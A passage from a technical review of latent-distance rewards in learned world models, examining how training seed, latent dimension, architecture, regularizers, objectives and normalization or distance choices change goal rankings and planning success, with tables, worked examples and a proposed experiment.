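| Rank correlation with straight-line distance | 0.456 ± 0.033 | 0.690 ± 0.034 |
| Correct first move | 64.7% ± 10.1 | 70.9% ± 4.5 |

The correlations hardly changed between seeds, and DCP had the higher correlation with route length for all five. The share of correct first moves varied more, especially for CRL. Encoders can be about equally good at ordering positions across the whole maze and still lead an agent to different next moves.

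Similar correlations with the truth also do not mean that the encoders agree with each other, because they may make different mistakes. If two encoders have rank correlations *r*₁ and *r*₂ with the true distances, the correlation between them, *r*₁₂, can be as low as

*r*₁*r*₂ − √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)).

This lower limit is 0.14 for two DCP encoders at 0.756 and −0.56 for two CRL encoders at 0.471. If the encoders' errors were unrelated, the correlation between them would be *r*₁*r*₂, or 0.57 for DCP and 0.22 for CRL. The stable averages in the table are compatible with all of these values.

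Each agent in this design also gathers its own training data as it learns, so a new seed changes the data as well as the initial weights. In LeWorldModel the recorded data stay the same across seeds, so the seed could have a smaller effect.

### Task success

Maes and colleagues retrained three world models, LeWorldModel, PLDM and DINO-WM, with three seeds each and tested every run on the same 50 PushT trajectories, with goals 25 steps away. LeWorldModel and PLDM train their own encoders, while DINO-WM trains only a predictor and takes its latents from DINOv2, a frozen pretrained image encoder.

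| Model | Success rate over three seeds | Does the encoder change with the seed? |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 96.0% ± 2.8 | Yes |
| PLDM | 78.0% ± 5.0 | Yes |
| DINO-WM | 92.0% ± 1.6 | No |

Every DINO-WM run has the same distance fields, so its spread of 1.6 points must come from the predictor and the planner. The results are too coarse to attribute LeWorldModel's larger spread to its encoder. With 50 trajectories, each success adds 2 points to the success rate. If each run attempted each trajectory once, LeWorldModel's three success rates must have been either 92, 98 and 98 percent or 94, 94 and 100 percent. Independent attempts with a 96 percent chance of success would also give a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Maes and colleagues conclude that training is stable and reproducible, which fairly describes success on near goals, but the test could not have detected a modest effect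 of the encoder.

You et al. ran a much larger test of LeWorldModel. They trained it with three seeds on each of the four tasks and tested all three versions on the same 300 start-goal pairs at each of three distances. They also repeated every attempt with three planner seeds, which fix the random action sequences the planner draws. The table shows the success rates in percent for plain Euclidean distance, in order of training seed.

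| Task | Near goals (25 steps) | Middle goals (50 steps) | Far goals (75 steps in TwoRoom, 100 elsewhere) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 91.4, 92.2, 92.6 | 65.9, 69.7, 66.3 | 27.3, 31.8, 31.4 |
| Reacher | 99.6, 99.4, 99.7 | 95.6, 95.4, 95.6 | 80.6, 80.7, 81.6 |
| Cube | 47.6, 48.8, 46.3 | 42.7, 43.7, 44.6 | 34.8, 36.2, 34.7 |
| PushT | 90.6, 90.4, 88.8 | 43.3, 41.6, 43.1 | 12.8, 12.6, 13.1 |

The largest gap between seeds is 4.5 percentage points, on the far goals in TwoRoom. The first seed's 95 percent interval there is 22.6 to 32.1 percent, which includes the other two seeds' results. But that interval describes how the rate would vary with new pairs, and all three encoders were tested on the same pairs, so comparing their outcomes pair by pair would be a more sensitive test.

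You and colleagues also tested Maes and colleagues' released model on the same pairs. It succeeded on 85.3 percent of the near goals in TwoRoom and 84.7 percent in PushT, below all three of their own runs on each. Their three runs followed the released training recipe, so either the seed matters somewhat more than those runs suggest or some small difference in the set-up had an effect.

### How distances can vary while average success hardly moves

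The results on distances and on success may not conflict, because they come from different systems. Syrota and colleagues measured variational autoencoders, and LeWorldModel's distances could be more stable. But one result suggests that LeWorldModel's distances also vary between encoders. To build a graph-based distance, You and colleagues linked training images whose latents were close together, using the same images for every encoder. With the third encoder, one of the three graphs contained two links through the wall between the rooms. On far goals, success with that graph was 69 percent, compared with 93 to 98 percent for the other eight combinations of encoder and graph. The third encoder did not stand out in the plain success rates.

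If the distances vary, averaging over goals can hide the effect. A new seed may improve the ranking for some goals and worsen it for others, so different pairs fail in different runs while the total stays the same. The runs with the second and third seeds solved 31.8 and 31.4 percent of the far pairs in TwoRoom. If each pair counts as either solved or failed, the two encoders could have had different outcomes on anywhere from 0.4 to 63.2 percent of the pairs.

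The averages offer a partial test of whether one encoder's successes are related to another's. If they were unrelated, the average would vary across seeds about as much as it does across new random sets of 300 pairs. The table compares that amount, estimated from the intervals that You and colleagues report, with the observed spread across seeds for far goals, in percentage points.

| Task | Observed standard deviation across seeds | Expected if outcomes were unrelated |
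|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Reacher | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Cube | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| PushT | 0.3 | 1.7 |

On Reacher, Cube and PushT, the averages vary less across seeds than they would if the encoders' outcomes were unrelated. The three encoders probably succeeded and failed on mostly the same pairs, which would point to a shared cause, such as the training data. In TwoRoom, the averages vary as much as they would if the outcomes were unrelated, so different pairs may well have failed in different runs. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and this comparison can't replace counting which pairs failed in each run.

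The count requires no new training, because You and colleagues recorded the outcome for every pair. The baseline is how often two planner seeds give different outcomes with the same encoder, since the distance field is then identical. If two training seeds give different outcomes more often than that, retraining has changed which goals the agent can reach. But the predictor changes along with the encoder, so the count cannot separate their effects.

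A second explanation is that planners need only the local order of states. If the encoder from every seed ranks the states near a goal correctly, the agent will reach nearby goals with any of them, even if their latent distances differ widely across the rest of the map. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compared latent distance with true distance for 7,140 pairs of positions and, as on the TwoRoom grid, found latent distance reliable only at short range. The correlation was 0.668 for pairs less than 20 units apart, 0.182 for pairs 20 to 40 units apart, and never above 0.13 for pairs farther apart. Two states, 80 and 300 units from a goal, had almost the same latent distance to it.

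The maze experiments of Swaminathan and colleagues show that success can depend little on the overall order of the distances. In the U-shaped maze, DCP and CRL both averaged about 85 percent success over training, even though DCP's distances followed the true routes much more closely. CRL did better in an open room. The experiments compare methods rather than seeds, and the two policies also receive different inputs, but they still show that two agents can be about equally successful with quite different distance fields.

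The existing success rates fit the local explanation, since near goals are reached much more often than far ones in three of the four tasks, with every seed. They cannot confirm it, because they don't measure whether the encoders agree near the goal and disagree elsewhere. Separate rank correlations for near and far states would measure this.

Errors in the predictor can also hide differences between encoders. You and colleagues replaced the learned predictor with the simulator itself, which gave the planner the exact end state of each action sequence. On 100 near pairs in TwoRoom, success with Euclidean distance fell from 92 to 84 percent. Of the 16 pairs that failed with exact predictions, the planner had solved 11 with the learned predictor. In these cases the agent stopped beside the doorway, where moving towards the goal would at first have increased the latent distance. A prediction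 error may have made the right move look better than it was. Encoders trained from different seeds could therefore have different flaws in their distances but similar success rates. You and colleagues ran the simulator test with only one of the three encoders. Repeating it with all three would show how much the encoder alone affects success.

### The missing comparison of rewards

A brief literature search in December 2026 found no study that reports per-goal rank correlations or EPIC distances between encoders that differ only in training seed. Kucukahmetler, Hemmann and colleagues (2026) used the closest measure in *Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters*. They trained networks to forecast simulated systems, such as a double pendulum, and chose a fixed set of inputs as anchors. To compute rank similarity for an input, they ordered the anchors by their similarity to it under each of two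 encoders, then correlated the two orders. If the input is treated as the goal and the anchors as the states, this is a per-goal rank correlation. The networks had no goals or rewards, but they too could perform well without having similar geometry. Some, transformers in particular, forecast accurately even though their latents agreed poorly with those of other networks.

Other recent work ranks states or plans by latent distance and compares the result with ground truth. *EchoACE* (2026), which proposes latent distance as a progress signal for guiding heart ultrasound scans, compares it with physical distance on 65,520 pairs of images. One of its measures is Kendall's τ, the number of comparisons that two rankings order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total. In the four-point example with goal G, the plain and stretched encoders agree on one comparison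 of three, so τ is −1/3. Such a test would measure agreement between seeds if the physical distance were replaced with the latent distance from an encoder trained with a different seed.

TwoRoom would be a good place to run the experiment, because a grid covers the whole map and the true walking distances are known. It could proceed as follows:

1. Train 20 LeWorldModel encoders on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed. One run takes a few hours on a single GPU.
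2. Encode the same 1,882 grid images with every encoder, and use each image in turn as the goal.
3. For each goal and each pair of encoders, compute the rank correlation between the two distance fields. Compute the EPIC distance for the reward −*d* as well. Repeat both for the states nearest the goal.
4. Give all the encoders the same candidate plans for the same starts and goals, find the true end points with the simulator, and compare how the encoders rank them.

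The number of encoders matters more than the number of images. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders, networks that split another network's activity into separate features, across five and then 20 training seeds. The study estimated the uncertainty due to seeds with a jackknife, which repeats the calculation with one seed left out at a time. For the measured difference between two topics, the five-seed jackknife interval was almost three times as wide as an interval that allowed only for the choice of documents. With 20 seeds, an interval that allowed for both seeds and documents was less than half as wide as the five-seed jackknife interval.

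A frozen-encoder control would separate the encoder's effect on success from everything else. It would freeze one of the 20 encoders and train 20 new predictors for it with different seeds. The distance fields would be identical, so every per-goal correlation should equal 1, and any other value would point to a bug. Any variation in success would come from the predictor and planner. If success varied more across the 20 full retrainings, the extra variation would come from retraining the encoder, including its effect on what the predictor has to learn. Training several encoders with the same seed would show how much of the variation comes from tiny hardware differences rather than the seed.

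The candidate plans in the fourth step need to be chosen carefully. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares latent cost with true cost at the start, middle and end of the planner's search, because a cost that sorts random plans well may fail once all the remaining candidates are good. Candidates can also be too alike to rank. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) tested plans in 30 scenes where their true outcomes differed widely. The rank correlation between latent cost and true cost was 0.84 for a modified LeWorldModel and about zero for the plain version. In a harder setting, where the typical plan moved the object by only 2.6 pixels, the modified model's correlation fell to 0.12. Disagreement between two seeds on such plans would reveal little about their rewards.

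With true distances available, the researcher could also test whether the encoders make the same mistakes. For each goal, this would mean comparing *r*₁₂, the correlation between two encoders' distances, with *r*₁*r*₂, the product of their correlations with the true distances. If *r*₁₂ were higher than the product, the encoders would share errors, and if it were close to the product, their errors would be largely unrelated.

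## The effect of latent dimension, architecture and training objective

Designers often change the latent dimension, architecture or training objective when they retrain an encoder, not just the seed. These choices all influence which image features the encoder keeps and how much each one adds to the distance. Researchers have mostly tested them by building a world model with each option and measuring how often its planner reaches the goal.

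### Latent dimension

If the state has more variables than the latent has coordinates, any smooth encoder must map some different states to the same latent. Extra coordinates cause a different problem, because a regularizer such as SIGReg pushes every coordinate towards unit variance, so the encoder has to fill the extra ones with something that varies.

Suppose two coordinates hold an object's position and the rest hold details unrelated to it, such as a flickering background. One state has the object exactly at the goal position, and another has it an average distance away. With 8 coordinates in total, the first state is closer to the goal in latent distance about 70 percent of the time. This falls to 59 percent with 32 coordinates and 53 percent with 192, which is close to chance. If two encoders trained from different seeds each filled the extra coordinates with details unrelated to the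 other's, the correlation between their squared distances would be 2/192, or about 1 percent. Real encoders should do better, particularly in TwoRoom, where only the dot moves. The extra coordinates there can hold only functions of the dot's position, so nearby states still get similar latents.

Maes and colleagues varied LeWorldModel's latent dimension on PushT. Success dropped when the dimension was below about 184 and leveled off above that. Forced merging can't explain a threshold this high, because six numbers are enough to describe the pusher's position and the block's position and angle. Maes and colleagues concluded that the method is robust to the exact dimension, but they measured only success, not how latent distances changed.

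In *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models*, Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues (2026) retrained LeWorldModel at several latent dimensions and also tuned the regularizer's weight. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds with 200 test episodes each. The first column of results uses the dimension that did best on separate validation episodes.

| Task | Best dimension up to 192 | 96 | 192 | 384, with a larger encoder |
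|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 95.0 (32 dimensions) | 92.2 | 88.2 | 83.2 |
| PushT | 92.7 (160 dimensions) | 89.3 | 92.7 | 92.8 |
| Reacher | 84.5 (160 dimensions) | 82.0 | 83.7 | 84.7 |
| Cube | 72.3 (96 dimensions) | 72.3 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

On PushT, halving the dimension from 192 to 96 lowered performance by only about three points, so the threshold near 184 may depend on the other settings. Performance on TwoRoom, the simplest task, fell steadily as the dimension grew.

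A simulation by Achituve and colleagues suggests why. They trained encoders on two oscillators with a known state, made up of four variables (the positions and velocities). A linear probe recovered these variables with an average *R*² of 0.980 from four latent coordinates, 0.930 from six and 0.904 from eight. At each dimension, the latents had nearly equal variance in every direction, so with eight coordinates, linear functions of the four state variables could account for at most half of the latents' variance.

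ALeWM keeps a long latent but measures goal distance on only its first *k* coordinates. During training, the predictor receives only those *k* coordinates, with *k* varying at random, and must predict the whole next latent. Putting the most useful information first therefore lowers the encoder's prediction error. At test time, a small network chooses *k* based on the start and goal images. With latents of up to 192 coordinates, ALeWM reached 100 percent on TwoRoom using 8 coordinates and 79 percent on Cube using 16.

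The training seed affected the choice of *k*, the number of coordinates used to compute goal distance. On PushT, *k* was 64 in all 200 test episodes for two seeds, and 32 in all but three episodes for the third. The success rate was still exactly 96 percent for all three seeds, though the successful episodes were not necessarily the same.

Without retraining anything, Achituve and colleagues also computed the distance between the full predicted and goal latents instead of only their first *k* coordinates. Average success stayed at 96 percent on PushT but fell from 85.8 to 83.5 percent on Reacher and from 79.0 to 75.2 percent on Cube.

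### Architecture and pretrained encoders

When several solutions satisfy the training objective equally well, the architecture can affect which one training reaches. A convolutional network such as ResNet-18 applies the same small filters across the image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns how to combine information from them. These designs make different functions of the image easier to learn, so the two networks might fill surplus latent coordinates differently.

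On PushT, Maes and colleagues report 96.0 percent success (± 2.8) with LeWorldModel's vision transformer and 94.0 percent (± 3.3) with ResNet-18. They describe the method as largely agnostic to the choice of encoder. The gap is one trajectory in 50, so the test showed no clear difference in success. It did not compare the encoders' distances.

Other parts of the system affected success much more. Replacing the planner's usual search with gradient-based methods reduced success from 96 percent to between 26 and 84 percent, even though it left every distance between encoded images unchanged. Training the predictor without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, reduced success to 78 percent. The size of a change in success therefore doesn't show whether goal rankings changed.

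The best latent dimension also depends on the size of the encoder. When Achituve and colleagues switched to a larger vision transformer, the best dimension fell from 96 to 16 for Cube and from 160 to 64 for Reacher. An experiment that varies one choice at a time would not reveal this dependence.

Using a pretrained encoder means accepting design choices made for another purpose. DINO-WM uses the frozen DINOv2 encoder and represents each image with roughly 200 vectors, whereas LeWorldModel uses one. On TwoRoom, a linear probe recovers the dot's position less well from DINO-WM's latents than from LeWorldModel's (a correlation of 0.824, compared with 0.996), but DINO-WM plans better. A longer latent therefore doesn't always hurt planning, and neither a latent's length nor its probe score predicts how well its distances guide a planner.

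The choice of layer matters even within one pretrained network. O'Mahoney and Havoutis (*DistAL*, 2026) used a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. They scored each camera view by its average distance to the ten nearest latents from the model's training data. They tested the score by computing the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt would score higher than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance.

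| Task | Latents from the image encoder | Image latents after the language model |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated) | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| LIBERO-plus (simulated) | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Removing a pen lid | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Unplugging an Ethernet cable | 0.94 | 0.76 |

On LIBERO, changing the layer reversed the result. With latents from the later layer, successful attempts tended to be farther from the training data than failed ones, so a reward for staying close would usually have favored failures.

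O'Mahoney and Havoutis used the image encoder's latents for their reward. On the cable task, the resulting policy succeeded 87 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a policy trained with a reward based only on success and failure. On the pen lid task, the rates were 52 and 48 percent, too small a difference to be conclusive with 50 attempts each. The lid often slipped from a correct grasp, and the camera images hardly showed this. They did not train policies with the later latents. Their reward also measures distance to a body of data rather than to one goal, so the table doesn't show how goal rankings would differ between layers.

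### Regularizers, weights and reconstruction

The weight λ in LeWorldModel's loss balances accurate prediction against Gaussian latents. Shrinking a coordinate that is hard to predict reduces the prediction error, and the regularizer pushes back. As a simplified model, take one coordinate with variance *v* and suppose the predictor fails to explain a share *e* of it. If a penalty λ(*v* − 1)² stands in for SIGReg, training minimizes

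*ev* + λ(*v* − 1)²,

which gives *v* = 1 − *e*/(2λ), or zero if that is negative. With *e* = 0.05, the variance is 0.875 for λ = 0.2 and 0.5 for λ = 0.05. A perfectly predictable coordinate keeps a variance of 1 in both cases. Changing λ therefore stretches the latent space unequally, here by a factor of √(0.875/0.5) ≈ 1.32, and can swap two states if their distances to the goal differ by less than that factor. At λ = 0.025 the coordinate vanishes, and states that differ only in it merge.

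In Maes and colleagues' tests on PushT, success peaked when the weight λ was near 0.09, stayed above 80 percent from 0.01 to 0.2, and fell sharply at 0.5. They describe the method as robust to λ. A wide range of weights therefore gives a usable planner, but the goal rankings could still vary within that range.

The weight β in a variational autoencoder has a similar effect, which is easy to calculate if the encoder and decoder are linear. If *u* is the variance that one independent feature contributes to the pixels, measured in units of the decoder's assumed noise variance, then after training the latent mean for that feature has variance 1 − β/*u*, or zero if β exceeds *u*. For example, if a large robot arm has *u* = 100 and a small block has *u* = 6, setting β to 6 reduces the variance to zero for the block but only to 0.94 for the arm.

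| β | Latent variance for the arm | Latent variance for the block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0 |

With β = 1, the arm and the block count almost equally in the distance. With β = 5, the value RIG used, the arm dominates. With β = 10, the encoder does not encode the block, so a state can have zero latent distance to the goal with the block in the wrong place. These numbers illustrate the mechanism but do not describe RIG's latents, because RIG's networks are not linear.

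Reconstruction can also make an encoder keep details that don't matter for the task, because it rewards keeping whatever changes many pixels. When Maes and colleagues added a reconstruction loss to LeWorldModel, success on PushT fell from 96.0 percent (± 2.8) to 86.0 percent (± 7.5). They suggest that the encoder may have stored visual details irrelevant to control. Success also varied more across seeds, but three seeds are too few to tell whether the added loss caused this.

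*QQWorld* (Yu, Hu and Xu, 2026) changes only the form of LeWorldModel's regularizer, SIGReg. SIGReg pulls outlying latents towards the center, but the pull is strongest at about 1.4 standard deviations and falls to about 1 percent of that strength at 5, so outliers can persist. QQWorld instead sorts the latents' values along each direction and pulls each value towards the value of the same rank in a sorted Gaussian sample, so the pull grows with the error. Only 10 percent of Gaussian latents should exceed a certain length. About 31.5 percent of LeWorldModel's latents exceeded it, compared with 12.3 percent of QQWorld's.

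Outliers matter because a latent with a very large norm is far from almost every goal. Even with Gaussian latents, about a third of the variation in squared distance to a typical goal comes from the norm of the state's own latent, which is the same for every goal. Heavier tails raise this share, so a state's rank depends more on its latent's norm, regardless of the goal.

The new regularizer raised average success from 79.75 to 85.08 percent across four tasks and six random seeds. On PushT, success rose from 84.7 to 91.0 percent, but the information probes could recover from the latents barely changed. For example, the correlation between the block's true angle and a linear probe's prediction rose from 0.908 to 0.910. These results are consistent with a change in the geometry of the latents, but the predictor also changed, and Yu and colleagues did not compare goal rankings.

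Batch size, which designers often choose to fit the available memory, also mattered. With the new regularizer, average success was 65.4 percent with batches of 32 training examples and 85.1 percent with batches of 128. The regularizer sorts the latents in each batch to estimate where each one belongs in the distribution, and this estimate is poor when the batch is small. When Yu and colleagues included latents from the two previous batches in the sort, success with batches of 32 rose to 83.5 percent.

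### Objectives that give distance a meaning

An objective can also specify what the distance should be. The most direct way is to choose a target *n*ᵢⱼ for each pair of states, such as the number of steps between them, and minimize

Σ (‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖ − *n*ᵢⱼ)².

If training reduces this loss to zero, every seed gives the same distances on the training pairs, even if the latents differ, because the designer's choice of targets determines those distances.

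Euclidean distances between latents can't match some sets of target distances exactly. Suppose four places surround a pillar, so that each is one step from its two neighbors and two steps from the place opposite. To match these distances, two opposite places would both have to lie exactly halfway between the other two, so they would share one latent even though they should be two steps apart. The best compromise is a square in which neighbors are 1.21 apart and opposite places are 1.71 apart. Every seed that reached this optimum would give the same slightly wrong distances but still rank goals correctly. Euclidean distance is also the same in both directions, so it can't represent a task in which going from A to B takes fewer steps than going back.

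A less direct approach is to make the latents of successive frames move in a straight line. If every step moves the latent by the same vector, distance from the starting point is proportional to the number of steps. Even a gentle bend can put a later state closer to the start than an earlier one. Suppose each step has length 1 and turns in the same direction by about 26 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.9 between successive steps). The latent is then 4.04 from its starting point after five steps but only 3.47 after ten.

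Maes and colleagues measured this cosine similarity on PushT and found that LeWorldModel's paths became straighter during training, though no term in its loss encourages this. They were also straighter than the paths of PLDM, which has a loss term that encourages smooth change over time. Maes and colleagues suggest that applying SIGReg separately at each time step leaves the encoder free to straighten its paths. They cite work by Wang and colleagues in which straighter paths helped planning. A straight path makes distances along it meaningful, but it doesn't determine the distance between states on different paths, which a planner also needs to compare alternatives.

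To control the distances between latents, the training objective has to act on those distances directly. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) trained transformers to answer questions about 5,075 real cities, identified only by code numbers. Models trained only to give the distance between two cities formed thread-like structures rather than a map, and their latents were particularly unlike those from the other tasks. A network can compute distances in its later layers without placing nearby cities close together in an earlier one.

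### Training on several tasks

Park also tested whether training on more tasks makes encoders more alike. The idea is that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one. The seven tasks included finding the angle between three cities, calculating the area of a triangle, and determining whether two line segments cross. Park trained three seeds for each setting and compared the models with CKA.

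Models trained on a single task learned representations that varied considerably, even between seeds of the same task. Average CKA between models with no task in common was higher when each had trained on two or three tasks, and leveled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. Training on several tasks also reduced the variation between seeds. The single-task models performed well on their own tasks, except for the crossing task, which no model learned when trained on it alone. Good performance on one task therefore constrained the geometry only loosely, and training on additional tasks constrained it more.

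If this carries over to latent-distance rewards, training the encoder on several tasks at once could make the reward less dependent on the seed. However, Park's models processed text and had no goals or rewards. Two encoders with a CKA of 0.85 can also rank states differently by distance to the goal. The plain and stretched encoders in the four-point example have a CKA of 0.91, yet the state nearest the goal differs between them.

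Extra objectives can also harm an encoder. Yu and colleagues tested SMWM, a variant of LeWorldModel that is also trained to infer the action between consecutive latents. Its success rate was higher than LeWorldModel's on Cube (84.3 percent against 67.3) but lower on Reacher (73.0 percent against 82.7). When Achituve and colleagues trained one ALeWM on both TwoRoom and a robot-control dataset, success on TwoRoom fell to 36 percent, though combining two environments is different from giving a model several tasks in the same one. Neither study tested whether its additions made encoders trained from different seeds agree more.

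### Comparing many choices at once

Wayland, Coupette and Rieck (2024), in *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations*, propose training a model for every reasonable combination of choices (such as the architecture, its settings, the data, the learning rate and the seed) and studying the whole collection. They call the collection a multiverse and their method PRESTO.

PRESTO describes the shape of each model's latents in four steps:

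1. Encode a dataset and, if desired, divide the latents by their approximate overall diameter.
2. Project the latents onto a few dimensions.
3. Track how the points join up as the scale increases, recording when separate clusters merge and when loops and hollow spaces appear and fill in. This technique is called persistent homology.
4. Turn the record into a set of curves, called a persistence landscape.

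The PRESTO distance between two models is the distance between their landscapes. Rotating, reflecting or shifting the latent space doesn't change its shape, and dividing by the diameter removes the effect of uniform scaling. The method can compare encoders that have different latent dimensions or were given different images.

PRESTO is unsuitable for comparing goal rankings because it doesn't track which latent belongs to which state. Suppose an encoder swapped the plain latents of states A and B. The four points would form the same shape, so the PRESTO distance would be zero, but the ranking for goal G would reverse from B, C, A to A, C, B. Wayland and colleagues found no consistent relationship between PRESTO distances and CKA scores.

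To measure the effect of one choice, they group the models so that only that choice varies within each group. They then calculate how much the size of the landscape, ‖*L*‖, varies within each group and average over the groups:

sensitivity = √(average over groups of the variance of ‖*L*‖).

Two landscapes of equal size but different shape add nothing to this sensitivity score, so a low score doesn't guarantee that the latents have the same shape.

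Wayland and colleagues applied the method to three kinds of autoencoder: β-VAE, InfoVAE and WAE. They tried 24 combinations of three settings, such as the weights of the loss terms, for each kind, using five image datasets and two training-set sizes, for a total of 720 configurations. InfoVAE was the least stable and had the largest share of unusual latent spaces. Its sensitivities also varied most, so the effect of changing one setting depended heavily on the values of the others. Among β-VAEs, models with similar losses often had landscapes of quite different sizes, so performance predicted latent structure poorly.

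These 720 configurations did not include repeated seeds, so some of the differences between settings could be due to chance in training. A similar study of latent-distance rewards could keep PRESTO's grid, replace its distance with the per-goal rank correlation, and train several seeds for each combination. If encoders with 96 and 192 dimensions agreed as closely as two seeds of the same encoder, changing the dimension would have no detectable effect on the rankings. For LeWorldModel, a grid of three latent dimensions, two architectures and three regularizer weights, with five seeds each, would take 90 training runs.

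## The effect of normalization and of the distance function

A designer can change a latent-distance reward without retraining the encoder, either by rescaling the latents before taking the distance or by replacing Euclidean distance with another function. For a given goal, either change can alter how states rank by distance to that goal. On TwoRoom, a new distance function raised success on the farthest goals from 27 to 95 percent with the same encoder, while a new training seed changed that success rate by less than 5 percentage points.

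### Four ways to rescale latents

Unit-length scaling divides each latent by its own length, so distance then ranks states in the same order as cosine similarity does.

Unit-variance scaling divides each coordinate by its standard deviation over a reference dataset. This increases the weight of coordinates that vary little in the data relative to those that vary a lot.

Whitening does the same for every direction in the latent space, including directions that combine several coordinates. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the latents, the squared distance after whitening is

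(*z* − *g*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *g*).

Its square root is a Mahalanobis distance, the general name for a distance that weights directions by an inverse covariance matrix.

Nair and colleagues tried a precision-weighted distance, which divides each coordinate by the encoder's standard deviation for that coordinate, so the coordinates with the smallest standard deviations get the most weight.

Suppose the goal's latent is (2, 6). Across the data, the two coordinates have standard deviations of 6 and 2 and a correlation of 0.8. The encoder's own standard deviations are 2.5 and 1. The table gives the distance from the goal to each of three states.

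| Distance | State 1, at (8, 8) | State 2, at (8, 6) | State 3, at (2, 9) | Nearest to farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 6.32 | 6 | 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After unit-length scaling | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 3, 1, 2 |
| After unit-variance scaling | 1.41 | 1 | 1.5 | 2, 1, 3 |
| After whitening | 1.05 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| With the encoder's own variances | 3.12 | 2.4 | 3 | 2, 3, 1 |

The five distances give five different orders, and each state comes first at least once. State 1 comes first after whitening because both its coordinates are higher than the goal's. The two coordinates usually rise together in the data, so whitening gives this kind of difference less weight.

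The effect of unit-length scaling also depends on where the origin lies. If the mean latent is (5, 7) and the designer subtracts it before scaling, state 1 points in exactly the opposite direction from the goal and drops from second place to last. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a check for whether a text encoder's geometry makes cosine similarity reliable.

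LeWorldModel's regularizer pushes latents toward a Gaussian distribution. If they matched it, the length of the state's latent would account for about a third of the variance in squared distance across random states. Cosine similarity ignores that length, so its correlation with squared distance would be about 0.82 in absolute value, and switching to it would reorder many states even in this ideal case.

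### What whitening removes and what it costs

Whitening cancels any invertible linear difference between two encoders. Suppose a retrained encoder outputs *z*′ = *Mz* + *b*, where *M* is any invertible matrix. Its latents have the covariance matrix *M*Σ*M*ᵀ, so the squared distance after whitening is

(*z* − *g*)ᵀ *M*ᵀ (*M*Σ*M*ᵀ)⁻¹ *M* (*z* − *g*) = (*z* − *g*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *g*).

The two sets of whitened latents can differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift, so every distance is the same in both. In the four-point example, the plain encoder ranks the points B, C, A and the stretched encoder ranks them A, B, C. After whitening with the four points as the reference data, both encoders rank them B, A, C, which matches neither original order.

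Unit-variance scaling removes this stretch too, because the stretch runs along the coordinate axes. But the scaling can also make an otherwise harmless rotation harmful. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 9 and 1, and two states differ from the goal by (3, 0) and (0, 2), their distances after scaling are 1 and 2. If a retrained encoder rotates the latents by 45 degrees, both coordinates have a variance of 5, and the scaled distances become 1.34 and 0.89. Their order reverses, even though the plain Euclidean distances are still 3 and 2. SIGReg has no preferred axes, so unit-variance scaling could add to the seed variance of an encoder like LeWorldModel's.

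The drawback of whitening is that noisy directions count as much as informative ones. Suppose one coordinate holds an object's position, with a standard deviation of 1, and another holds only noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01. In one state, the object is exactly at the goal, but the noise coordinate differs from the goal's by a typical amount, 0.014. In another, the object is one unit from the goal and the noise coordinate is the same as the goal's. The first state is closer to the goal before whitening, at a distance of 0.014 compared with 1, but farther from it after whitening, at 1.41 compared with 1.

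Results from two TwoRoom encoders suggest that this drawback could matter. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* reports a rank correlation between latent distance and true distance of 0.846 for the encoder with an effective rank of 18.6, and 0.445 for the one with an effective rank of 67.8. Whitening would raise both effective ranks to 192, the maximum. The encoders' training also differed in other ways, so effective rank may not be the cause of the difference in correlation.

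A designer can reduce this problem by adding a small constant to every variance before inverting Σ, but the result then depends on the encoder's original scale again. Whitening also doesn't remove bending. The three encoders whose third coordinates were different quadratic functions of position already had white latents, but each still ranked the four points differently.

### Weights from the encoder and learned weights

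Nair and colleagues compared plain Euclidean distance with a distance weighted by the encoder's variances on three simulated tasks, with five seeds each. Euclidean distance matched or outperformed the weighted distance on all three. The encoder was not strictly fixed, because it kept training during practice, but every version they compared used the same training method.

Nair and colleagues suspected extreme rewards, and the linear autoencoder from the previous section suggests another possible reason. With β = 5, the encoder's own variance is 0.05 for the arm's coordinate and 0.83 for the block's. Under plain distance, the arm contributes about 5.7 times as much as the block to a typical squared distance. Dividing each squared difference by the encoder's variance raises this to 95 times, because that variance is smallest for whatever changes the most pixels. Scaling both coordinates to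 unit variance would make their contributions equal.

The probabilistic argument for the weighted distance is also incomplete. The log probability of the goal latent includes the term −Σ log σᵢ, which the distance omits, where σᵢ is the encoder's standard deviation for coordinate *i*. If these standard deviations are larger for some images than others, the term varies from state to state, and the state with the smallest weighted distance may not be the one that makes the goal most probable.

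The weights can also be learned. *PAMD* (Roh, Bae and Choi, 2026) trained encoders so that the latent distance between two states would match the difference in their rewards and likely futures. It replaced a fixed distance with a Mahalanobis distance whose matrix a small network chooses for each pair of states. On a simulated running task, the agent's average return over five seeds rose from 350 to 524. Learning a separate weight for each coordinate worked less well than learning the full matrix, so weighting combinations of coordinates was useful. The encoder was trained together with each distance, so this experiment doesn't show how the new distance would affect fixed latents.

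In another test, Roh and colleagues froze the encoder and replaced the distance formula with an unrestricted network that took two latents and output a number. The network fitted the training target almost completely. A flexible enough distance function can therefore supply an order that the encoder's geometry lacks.

### When training leaves the scale undetermined

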